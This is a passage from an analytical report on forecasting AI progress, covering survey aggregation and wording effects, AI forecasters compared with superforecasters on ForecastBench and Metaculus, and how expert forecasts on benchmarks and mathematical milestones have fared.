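Another way to deal with shared information is to ask experts about it. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues, 2025) studies experts who see overlapping pieces of evidence about a number, which is the sum of all the pieces.

In an invented case, three experts start from the same baseline and all know a piece of evidence worth +10. Each also has a private piece, worth +2, −3 and +4 respectively, so the correct total is 13. Their forecasts are 12, 7 and 14. The average is 11, and adding the forecasts up would count the shared evidence three times. The surveyor now asks the first expert to predict the second expert's forecast. The first expert doesn't know the second's private evidence and expects it to be zero on average, so she predicts 10, which is the value of the shared evidence. The surveyor can then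 subtract 10 from each forecast to get the private values, and calculate 10 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 13.

One extra question is enough in this case because all the overlap comes from a single piece of evidence. In the general model, any subset of experts may share evidence that the others lack. Frongillo and colleagues measure error on a scale where 0 means using all the experts' information perfectly and 1 means doing no better than the baseline. They prove that with d queries to n experts, where d is at most n, the best achievable error in the worst case is

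1 − d/n.

With 20 experts and five queries, the worst-case error is therefore 0.75. With 20 queries, it is zero if the surveyor asks the right ones. An ordinary survey of 20 people already collects at least 20 answers, so the improvement comes from changing the questions.

Some of these queries are hard to answer because an expert may have to predict what one colleague expects another to say. Frongillo and colleagues also limit how many people's beliefs a query may involve and how long the chain of reasoning may be. With rules that add up weighted answers, the worst-case error stays close to 1 when the limit on people is much smaller than the square root of the panel size, n, and falls rapidly once the limit is much larger than that. In a panel of 100, respondents would have to reason about considerably more than ten colleagues to get this rapid fall in error.

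The proof assumes that every expert knows how evidence is distributed among the others, but AI researchers have only a vague idea of what their colleagues have read, and people tend to assume that others think as they do. A practical version would ask a random subset of the panel to give their own forecasts and also predict the panel's median. If a respondent disagrees with the median but predicted it correctly, the disagreement probably reflects private evidence or a different judgement. If the prediction was far off, the respondent may have missed something that everyone else knows.

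### Wording as a shared error

Everyone who answers a question reads the same words, so a misleading phrase can shift all the answers together. In AI Impacts' surveys, for example, some participants estimate when unaided machines will be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimate when all labour will be fully automatable, which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, but the estimates for occupations are decades later.

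The group's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the survey of December 2024, and Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main forecast dates from it. The table compares them with the earlier results from Grace and colleagues. Each date is the year by which the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
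| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Any date is at least 28 years from one or both of the 2024 answers. If the two questions describe the same development, at least one answer is therefore wrong by 28 years or more, and inviting another thousand researchers would not have removed that error. The gap between the answers is also much larger than the five-year change in the forecast for tasks between 2023 and 2024. According to Portfolio.hu, the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large but think that differences in definition and question format may be part of the reason.

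Question format also has a large effect. In 2023, the median answer from respondents who gave dates was a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 20 years. Respondents who gave probabilities for fixed years put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

The wording of a question can also change when others repeat a result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites the 69-year gap of 2023 but describes the task question as asking when machines could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. The question actually asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply, which is much harder.

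A surveyor can reduce this kind of error without buying more answers, by giving different wordings to random parts of the panel. Suppose the error variance of one answer consists of 0.3v that everyone shares under any wording, 0.2v that comes from the particular wording, and 0.5v that is individual. With W wordings whose errors are independent, the variance of the average is

0.3v + 0.2v/W + 0.5v/n.

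Fifty respondents with one wording give 0.51v, as before. Dividing the same fifty among four wordings gives 0.36v, a greater improvement than adding any number of respondents to the single wording. The inputs are invented, and real wordings will share some of their errors, but the comparison shows why Adamczewski's approach is attractive. He combined the task and occupation questions and got a median-based 50% date of 2073. He also found that the earlier dates for tasks had received far more publicity than the dates for occupations.

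All the versions must have the same resolution criteria, or the surveyor will be averaging forecasts of different events. The surveyor can still vary the order of the questions, the background information, and whether respondents give dates or probabilities. Wording has little effect on some answers. In the 2024 survey, the average probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 18.3% on the general version and 18.2% when the researchers pooled three versions.

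### Reading disagreement correctly

Readers can also misinterpret the answers, as happened with LEAP's question about the share of panelists who would choose each scenario for AI progress. The average expert's figure for "rapid" was 23%, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*. One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another might see a 23% chance that everyone will and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both would answer 23%, but the first is sure that "rapid" will lose the vote.

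The same confusion can arise when a report combines respondents' quantile forecasts into one wide distribution. The width has two sources: each respondent is unsure, and respondents disagree. The total variance is the sum of the two:

average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of their central values.

For instance, if half a panel expects a benchmark score of 50 and half expects 70, each with a standard deviation of 10, both terms are 100.

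An even split like this one would suggest that the individual ranges are too narrow. If respondents judged their own uncertainty correctly, the average variance they state would equal v, their expected squared error. The variance between respondents is (1 − c)v, so the two could be equal only if c were zero. That is unlikely for forecasts about AI, because the same surprises in progress affect everyone's errors. With a correlation of 0.5, an even split would mean that respondents state an average variance of only 0.5v, half of what their errors justify. The combined distribution would then have a variance of v, which is about right for a single respondent's error but too wide for the panel's average, whose error variance is about 0.5v.

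## AI systems as additional respondents

An AI system can answer the same forecast questions as an expert for much less money. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Even one LEAP expert's answer to one question costs about $30. The best AI forecasters are systems built around language models. One from the company Cassi, for example, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

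### Repeated answers and long records

Asking the same AI system the same question many times is cheap, but it improves accuracy only slightly. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) combined ten runs of a GPT-5.1 forecaster that could search the news, which lowered its Brier score by 6.6%. By the formula for correlated errors, this implies a correlation of about 0.93 between the runs' errors, so even unlimited repeats would lower the score by only about 7%.

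The larger benefit is that an AI system can build a long record quickly. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters, has 500 questions in each round. A new system enters its preliminary ranking once 225 questions have resolved, typically after ten days. A LEAP member answering six questions a month would need about three years to answer 225. If the noise on one question has 25 times the variance of lasting skill, as in the earlier illustration, the shrinkage factor after 225 questions is 0.9. The real figure is probably lower because many of the questions are about prices and economic series that move together. The record also applies only to one version of a system, so the surveyor has to start again when the developer replaces the underlying model.

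### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two kinds of yes-or-no questions. It generates "dataset questions" from series such as share prices and economic statistics, and takes "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting sites. It ranks forecasters by an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after adjusting for question difficulty. A forecaster who always answered 50% would score 50, and one with perfect foresight would score 100.

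The adjustment is necessary because the superforecasters and the current AI systems have answered no questions in common. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that, for market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024. On the 57 market questions that have since resolved, their combined forecast scored 0.083 and the market scored 0.100, a lead of 0.017 for the superforecasters.

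The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. Parity likely came earlier. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that equally accurate forecasters would show a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

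A high p-value does not prove equality, and the uncertainty is still large. Dominus calculates that Cassi's system beat the market price by 0.022 Brier points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.006 to 0.040. The superforecasters' interval is 0.002 to 0.035. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Contests on shared questions

On 5 September 2026, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning system, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

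The Cup is weak evidence about the best humans, who may not have entered. It also rewards frequent updating, which does not help in a survey with one answer per question. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares placings in such contests to exhibition results.

The site's FutureEval tournaments allow a stricter comparison, because a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. The organisers select the bots on other questions, so luck on the shared questions does not affect the selection. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy, the bot team scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reports that it scored −1.25 in spring 2026, on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports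 a summer score of −0.26, and the difference was far from significant (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. Its criticisms are specific enough to check against later results.

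In *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), Good Judgment objected to early claims that AI systems had matched superforecasters. Those claims relied on the preliminary ranking, which covers only dataset questions. Language models have an advantage on these questions because they come with plenty of historical data. Four DeepMind systems ranked above the superforecasters in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April. On market questions, the superforecasters led the best AI system by 80.3 to 75.8.

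The July results answer the objection about preliminary scores, because they come from the main ranking, which includes both kinds of question. Cassi's system has also overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, by 76.6 to 75.6 in August. (The superforecasters' index fell without any new forecasts because ForecastBench rescales its index as the pool of questions gets harder.)

The objection about question types still holds in part. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The FutureEval results help address this objection because they cover politics, law, technology and AI, and include both numerical and yes-or-no questions. In the spring, bots did better than Pros on the 21 continuous numerical questions and worse on the others, though these samples are small.

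Good Judgment also complained that the AI systems were competing with a two-year-old set of forecasts. That remains true of ForecastBench, for which the institute planned a new superforecaster round in autumn 2026. FutureEval doesn't have this problem, but Hatch points out in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment's superforecasters. Another complaint was that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, but this matters less to a surveyor whose respondents also answer alone and only once.

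The last objection is that AI systems may just copy market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus calculates that submitting the displayed price unchanged would earn an index of 70.9. Cassi's system scores almost six points more, so it does more than copy the price. But 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. A surveyor should therefore choose a system with a good record and not assume that any recent model will do.

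### Routing questions among AI methods

Different AI methods suit different questions, so a surveyor could also route questions among them. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) tests ReliabilityRoute, a program that does this, on ForecastBench. The methods are fixed programs that imitate parts of AI forecasters, with no live web search, to keep the tests cheap and repeatable.

One method, the historical one, looks at how often a data series rose over similar periods in the past. Another imitates five agents that forecast from different evidence, takes their median and pushes it away from 50%. Two more search for evidence and weigh it. The router chooses among them using six features of the question and its evidence. This is the first version of its rule, fitted to questions from July 2024:

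| Feature | Threshold | Effect on routing |
|---|---|---|
| Historical coverage | At least 0.5 | Allows the historical method if the question has comparable past cases |
| Distance of the market or crowd forecast from neutral | At least 0.05 | Chooses the five-agent method |
| Distance of the source's usual probability from neutral | At least 0.18 | Chooses the historical method even without comparable cases |
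| Strength of evidence, for historical sources | At least 0.30 | Treats the evidence as noisy and chooses the five-agent method |
| Time to resolution | At most 400 days | Stops the historical method from controlling longer forecasts |
| Strength of search evidence, and disagreement within it | At least 0.50, and at most 0.35 | Allows the search method as a fallback |

On 1,077 questions from October 2025, the router had a Brier score of 0.1846, compared with 0.1876 for the historical method, which was the best single method. The 95% interval for the difference runs from an improvement of 0.0062 to a loss of 0.0005. A handwritten rule that assigned a method to each source of questions did as well as the router. Choosing the method that had scored best on each source in 2024 gave a score of 0.1949, worse than using the historical method throughout.

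The gain did not last. Over 16 question sets from March to December 2025, the fixed thresholds had an average Brier score of 0.1867, worse than the historical method's 0.1841. A version that refitted its thresholds before each set, using only sets that had already resolved, averaged 0.1839 and came first on seven of the 16. Its improvement over the fixed version was statistically significant, but its 0.0002 lead over the historical method was not. Changing one threshold at a time rerouted 4.3% of questions on average and changed the Brier score by 0.0007, more than three times that lead.

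Choosing the best method for each question with hindsight would have given 0.1196, but much of that apparent room for improvement is luck. If one method gives heads a 40% chance on a fair coin toss and another gives it 60%, each has an expected Brier score of 0.26. Picking the better forecast after the toss gives 0.16, but nobody could have known which one to pick beforehand.

### Weak points on AI milestones

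The impressive results come mostly from questions that resolve within months. Competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested them rigorously over several years. The 400-day limit in Wang's rule would alone keep the historical method from controlling most of LEAP's forecasts.

AI systems are also weak on conditional questions. The blog Astral Codex Ten reported in 2026, after conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, that AI systems had done significantly worse on them in a test about a year earlier. The researchers thought that current systems were still worse at them than top superforecasters. Surveys about AI often use such questions. For example, LEAP's question about the year AGI arrives assumes that it arrives before 2100.

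AI systems that answer related questions separately can also give inconsistent forecasts, such as a higher chance of reaching a milestone by 2030 than by 2040. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and revise the forecasts together, which lowered the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced these inconsistencies by 83%. Forcing the numbers to be consistent without using the reasoning lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%.

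Shared errors are harder to remove, because models train on similar text. Adding more systems soon stops helping. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the best bot scored −4.5 against the Pros on its own. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, but larger teams did worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1, although weak bots must account for part of that. Telling a system to adopt the view that AI progress will be fast does not produce a useful second opinion either. According to the institute's staff, the system only raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the implications.

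AI forecasters can make the same errors as people. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before the announcement of the Navier–Stokes solution.

AI forecasters also rely partly on market prices. When ForecastBench ran its own simple models, their typical index was 68 with the market price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. These models lack the search tools of the best systems, so the comparison overstates how much the best systems depend on the price. Still, a question about AI in 2035 will seldom have an informative market price.

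Answers can leak when a surveyor tests models on past questions to make up for the lack of long-range results. A model asked in 2026 to "forecast" a benchmark score from 2024 may have been trained on text that reports the score, or its search may return a later article. Yuan and colleagues limited the problem by using only questions released after the forecasting model's knowledge cutoff and filtering search results by date. These precautions leave only the months since the cutoff, which is too short a period to test five-year forecasts.

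### Which questions to send to experts

These strengths and weaknesses suggest a division of labour. A few different AI systems answer every question, and experts answer those where they are likely to change the combined forecast. The value of a change is easy to calculate. If a is the AI forecast, x the experts' average and y the outcome, then

((a + x)/2 − y)² = ½(a − y)² + ½(x − y)² − ¼(a − x)².

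If the AI systems and the experts have the same expected Brier score, averaging their forecasts lowers that score by a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. The gain is 0.0004 when the AI forecast is 30% and the expert forecast is 34%, and 0.04 when they are 20% and 60%. In the second case, the average improves on the AI forecast alone as long as the experts' expected Brier score is less than 0.08 worse than the AI systems'.

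The surveyor can estimate the typical gap between expert and AI forecasts for each kind of question from earlier waves that both groups answered. Until such waves exist, it is reasonable to prioritize sending experts questions that are conditional, more than a year from resolution, or without a market price or data series. Experts should answer before they see the AI forecasts, since seeing them first would pull the experts' answers toward them and shrink the gap. Experts may still consult an AI system on their own, as professional forecasters already do. The surveyor should also send experts a random sample of the remaining questions, to check whether the selection rule skips questions on which they would have disagreed with the AI systems.

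In an example with invented inputs, a surveyor has a list of 100 questions and a budget for 1,385 expert answers, the number in LEAP's second wave. Five AI systems could answer every question at $3 an answer for $1,500, the price of 50 expert answers. The remaining money would pay for 30 experts on each of 44 questions, and the surveyor could choose 34 of these by expected gap and ten at random. Without AI systems, the same budget would cover 46 questions with 30 experts each. Using AI systems would thus add forecasts on 54 more questions, but experts would answer two fewer.

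On short-dated questions, the best AI systems are cheap and about as accurate as strong human forecasters. There is weaker evidence that people contribute information that models lack. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) found that superforecasters added far more information to market prices than leading language models did, but that result rests on a single round of human forecasts and comes from a company in the forecasting business. *Not So Fast* cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market, while superforecasters have beaten the market.

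A forecaster at the AI company Mantic, among others, thinks people keep an edge over several years, but so far this is only an opinion. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues for combining superforecasters with AI but reports no measured gain from doing so. The ForecastBench and FutureEval comparisons also don't test a rule for sending selected questions to experts. A panel such as LEAP could test one cheaply by having AI systems answer each wave on the same day as the experts. As questions resolve, the surveyor could recalculate the combined forecasts without the expert answers that the rule would have skipped, to see how much accuracy those answers had added.

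## How experts and superforecasters have done on AI

A long record of resolved forecasts about AI would make it easier to choose between experts, superforecasters and AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of one among the field's main weaknesses. A few surveys now have enough outcomes for a comparison, though most of their questions concern benchmarks and have horizons of only one to three years.

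In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned benchmark forecasts from paid forecasters. They expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to be about 13% in mid-2022 and about 50% in 2025, but it reached 50% in mid-2022.

### Forecasts made in 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave domain experts and superforecasters the same test over a longer period. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 80 of them as experts and 89 as superforecasters. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four of the resolved AI questions.

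| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For a benchmark score, this is presumably the chance the group gave to a result at least that high, so a group whose median forecast was exactly right would show 50%. If so, the experts were nearly right about QuALITY and too low on the rest, and the superforecasters were much too low on everything.

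Multiplying the four ratios between the groups' probabilities gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts, assuming the outcomes were independent. But rapid progress in language models underlies all four, and if they count as a single surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

The experts' lead on AI may reflect a general optimism about their own technology rather than knowledge of AI. On climate technology, experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters forecast $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. General optimism would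 produce this pattern, since it would make experts' forecasts more accurate in a field that moved fast and less accurate in one that moved slowly.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that differences between the tournament's groups largely cancelled out over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved on individual accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gain from choosing the most accurate group over the least accurate.

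### One year ahead, from a self-selected crowd

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the answers, counted 421 respondents, most of whom came through social media and a newsletter. Nearly three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the combined forecast for the same milestone was 2047.

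| Question | Level shown to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 41% |
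| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The later levels reflect OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was open. The median forecasts were almost exact on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a little high on SWE-Bench Verified and far too low on Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but a later update raised the result from 66% to 73%, leaving the forecast 13 points too low. The RE-Bench result is also uncertain, because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks.

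Part of the error on Cybench seems to have come from respondents' expectations about what AI companies would publish, rather than their views on capability. Many of those who explained their forecasts thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores, since these would attract scrutiny. A forecast of the best *reported* score therefore depends on companies' behaviour as well as their models.

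The revenue forecast was the worst miss, partly because the baseline was outdated. The $4.7 billion baseline included a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct baseline gives only $19 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about $3 billion of the $14 billion error.

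The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models pose. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. All three ratings went up. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, no better than answering 50% each time. The answers again depended on what the company decided to report as well as what its models could do.

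People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not significant, so a year of benchmark scores didn't show whose long-range view was more credible.

The AI Futures Project is known for forecasting rapid progress. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that members of its staff placed 10th, 16th and 41st among 413 ranked forecasters. It names only staff who agreed to share their results, and their colleague Eli Lifland chose the scoring method and decided how questions resolved. Later respondents had an advantage because they had already seen much of the year's progress. Among the 138 people who answered before o3 appeared, the person in 41st place overall came 8th.

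### LEAP's benchmark forecasts

LEAP selects its respondents more carefully, and its forecasts of AI benchmarks have been lower. The table compares its median forecasts with the results so far.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 1 January 2026 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 41% | Deadline passed |
| FrontierMath, 1 January 2028 | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% | 94% | Open |
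| FrontierMath, 1 January 2031 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% | Open |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | – | – | At least 33% | Open |
| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | At least 3.1 hours | Open |

The 94% comes from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which compares many forecasts with outcomes up to October 2026. Benjamin Todd is a LEAP panelist and scores his own forecasts along with everyone else's.

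The first FrontierMath forecast was too low, though the result fell just inside the typical expert's range. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert saw a 25% chance of a score above 41.3% by January 2026. The longer-range forecasts were much too low. The median expert's upper value was 70% for January 2028 and 93% for January 2031, and the best model had passed both by September 2026.

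AI Digest's respondents forecast 40% for the end of 2025, several months before LEAP's experts forecast 31%. Forecasting later should have helped LEAP's experts, but LEAP showed them a best score of 19%, from Epoch AI's own tests, while many of AI Digest's respondents saw o3's score of 24%. Some of LEAP's experts expected faster gains as scores approached the middle of the scale, while others thought the fastest progress was over.

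A small play-money market did better still on the longer horizon. In *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, traders at one point gave AI a 16% chance of first reaching 80% in 2025 and a 41% chance of doing so in 2026. Their median was therefore 2026, which was correct. LEAP's median expert did not expect even 75% until the end of 2030.

The 2028 and 2031 questions ask for the highest score up to each date, so later models cannot lower the result. The official figure could still differ from 94%. LEAP's rules call for a new evaluation on the April 2025 version if anyone changes the original problems, and systems-analysis.ru mentions extensive corrections to the benchmark in 2026.

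In November and December 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. Soon after the survey closed, a new OpenAI model beat the median expert's forecast for 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that the question will resolve to at least 33%, which the median expert expected for the end of 2030. A reader points out in a comment on the post that the test set had only 15 problems. The score rose from one correct answer to five, and the earlier leading models had already solved three between them. With so few problems, the best score among many models depends a good deal on luck, so this miss is weaker evidence than the one on FrontierMath.

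Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. The two figures may come from different problem sets, since the benchmark changes over time. Both are well above the median forecast.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures the longest software task, in hours of expert human work, that a model can complete with a success rate of at least 80%. The best figure in LEAP's April and May 2026 wave was 1.5 hours, and it rose to 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. That passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year but not the experts' or superforecasters' medians. Todd's summary, that most people expected three hours and AI got there in April, is slightly too harsh on the experts and superforecasters. He wrote in October that his own forecast of six hours seemed on track. If it proves correct, all three medians will have been far too low.

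Todd also seems to have understated his accuracy on FrontierMath. He reports having forecast 32% for the end of 2026, but LEAP asked about 1 January 2026. If his forecast was for that date, it was nine points too low, about the same as the median expert's.

LEAP's reports on these waves compare the groups' medians but don't score their accuracy. Medians can show which group was closer on a question, but not whether its members were individually more accurate or gave better ranges.

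### Famous mathematical problems

The largest error in the record concerns mathematics. In its December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. LEAP's panel answered a similar question in August and September 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, which puts the 50% point around 2038. The panel's groups hardly differed. On Metaculus (2024), the median of 17 forecasters was December 2035 for a stricter version, which required the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

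The first solution came on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system and a version of it for the proof checker Lean. The AI researchers' median was therefore about 28 years too late. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* adds that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day.

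LEAP's question is still open because it depends on a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* (2026) explains that the prize rules require journal publication and two years of acceptance by mathematicians before the institute convenes a committee. LEAP requires only a credible report of a solution, not a prize, so its question could resolve yes sooner. In December 2026, International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the institute had not decided whether to award the prize for Alpöge's proof. The institute's president had called the announcement historic but said that any award must wait for formal verification.

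This complicates the scoring. A forecast of 10% for the end of 2027 will get a Brier score of 0.81 if the institute reports a solution in time and 0.01 if it does not. The Forecasting Research Institute records that many panelists with low forecasts cited the two-year rule and argued that it made 2027 and 2030 almost impossible whatever AI achieved. Some of them may have expected AI to solve a problem sooner than their forecasts suggest. The scores alone will not distinguish them from the panelists who doubted that AI could produce the necessary new ideas, and who were wrong whichever way the question resolves.

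### Extending the trend

In the 2022 tournament, individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The median forecast was probably somewhat better than predicting no change, but it did not beat the trend. Trend extrapolation is therefore a sensible minimum standard for a paid panel, since it costs almost nothing.

However, the result covers all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute attributes it partly to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. On all five AI benchmarks in AI Digest's survey, by contrast, the median forecast was closer to the actual score than an assumption of no change would have been, even using the scores updated for o3.

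Forecasters who extend a trend must also choose a scale. The best score on FrontierMath was about 1% in June 2024 and 19% in April 2025. A straight line through those scores rises by about 1.8 percentage points a month. A straight line through their log odds becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to percentages, rising fastest around 50% and flattening near 100%.

| | January 2026 | September 2026 |
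|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 34% | 50% |
| S-shaped curve | 77% | 98% |
| Result | 41% | 94% |

The straight line was closer in January and the curve was closer in September, so a surveyor who promised in advance to "follow the trend" could have been right or badly wrong at either date. Still, the straight line reaches 77% by January 2028, while LEAP's median expert predicted only 55%. The typical expert therefore expected progress to slow down, and the forecast would have been much closer without that expectation.

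Todd describes making a similar mistake. In early 2025 he could not tell whether progress would continue at the faster pace seen since 2024 or return to the older, slower trend, so he often forecast something halfway between. The faster pace continued. He also thought of gains in percentage points, even though at the bottom of an S-shaped curve a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

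Extrapolation can be too slow as well: AI probably matched superforecasters some months before the date that the Forecasting Research Institute had projected.

### Who was closest

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. The 2022 tournament supports his findings on experts and superforecasters. LEAP supports them less clearly, because its superforecasters matched the experts' forecasts on FrontierMath and predicted slightly longer time horizons on METR's measure. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Todd also reports that superforecasters estimated OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, which the two companies had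 passed by July.

Todd's verdict on company leaders is harder to check because they chose what to predict and did not fix resolution criteria. He finds that what they predicted would happen within six months usually took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress by the AI Futures Project, is easier to compare with events. Todd puts actual progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace overall. But even this scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

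The next table compares the differences between groups with the error of the most accurate group. For the four tournament questions, the error is the distance between the group's probability and 50%, which an exactly right median would have produced.

| Question | Closest group | Largest gap between groups | Closest group's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (2022 tournament) | Experts | 12 points | 29 points |
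| MMLU (2022 tournament) | Experts | 18 points | 25 points |
| QuALITY (2022 tournament) | Experts | 23 points | 7 points |
| Olympiad gold (2022 tournament) | Experts | 6 points | 41 points |
| FrontierMath, January 2026 (LEAP) | Experts and superforecasters | 4 points | 10 points |
| FrontierMath, January 2028 (LEAP) | Experts and superforecasters | 17 points | At least 39 points |
| First Millennium Prize solution (LEAP) | No clear difference | Close to zero | About 12 years |
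| METR time horizon, end of 2026 (LEAP) | Not yet known | 0.5 hours | Not yet known |

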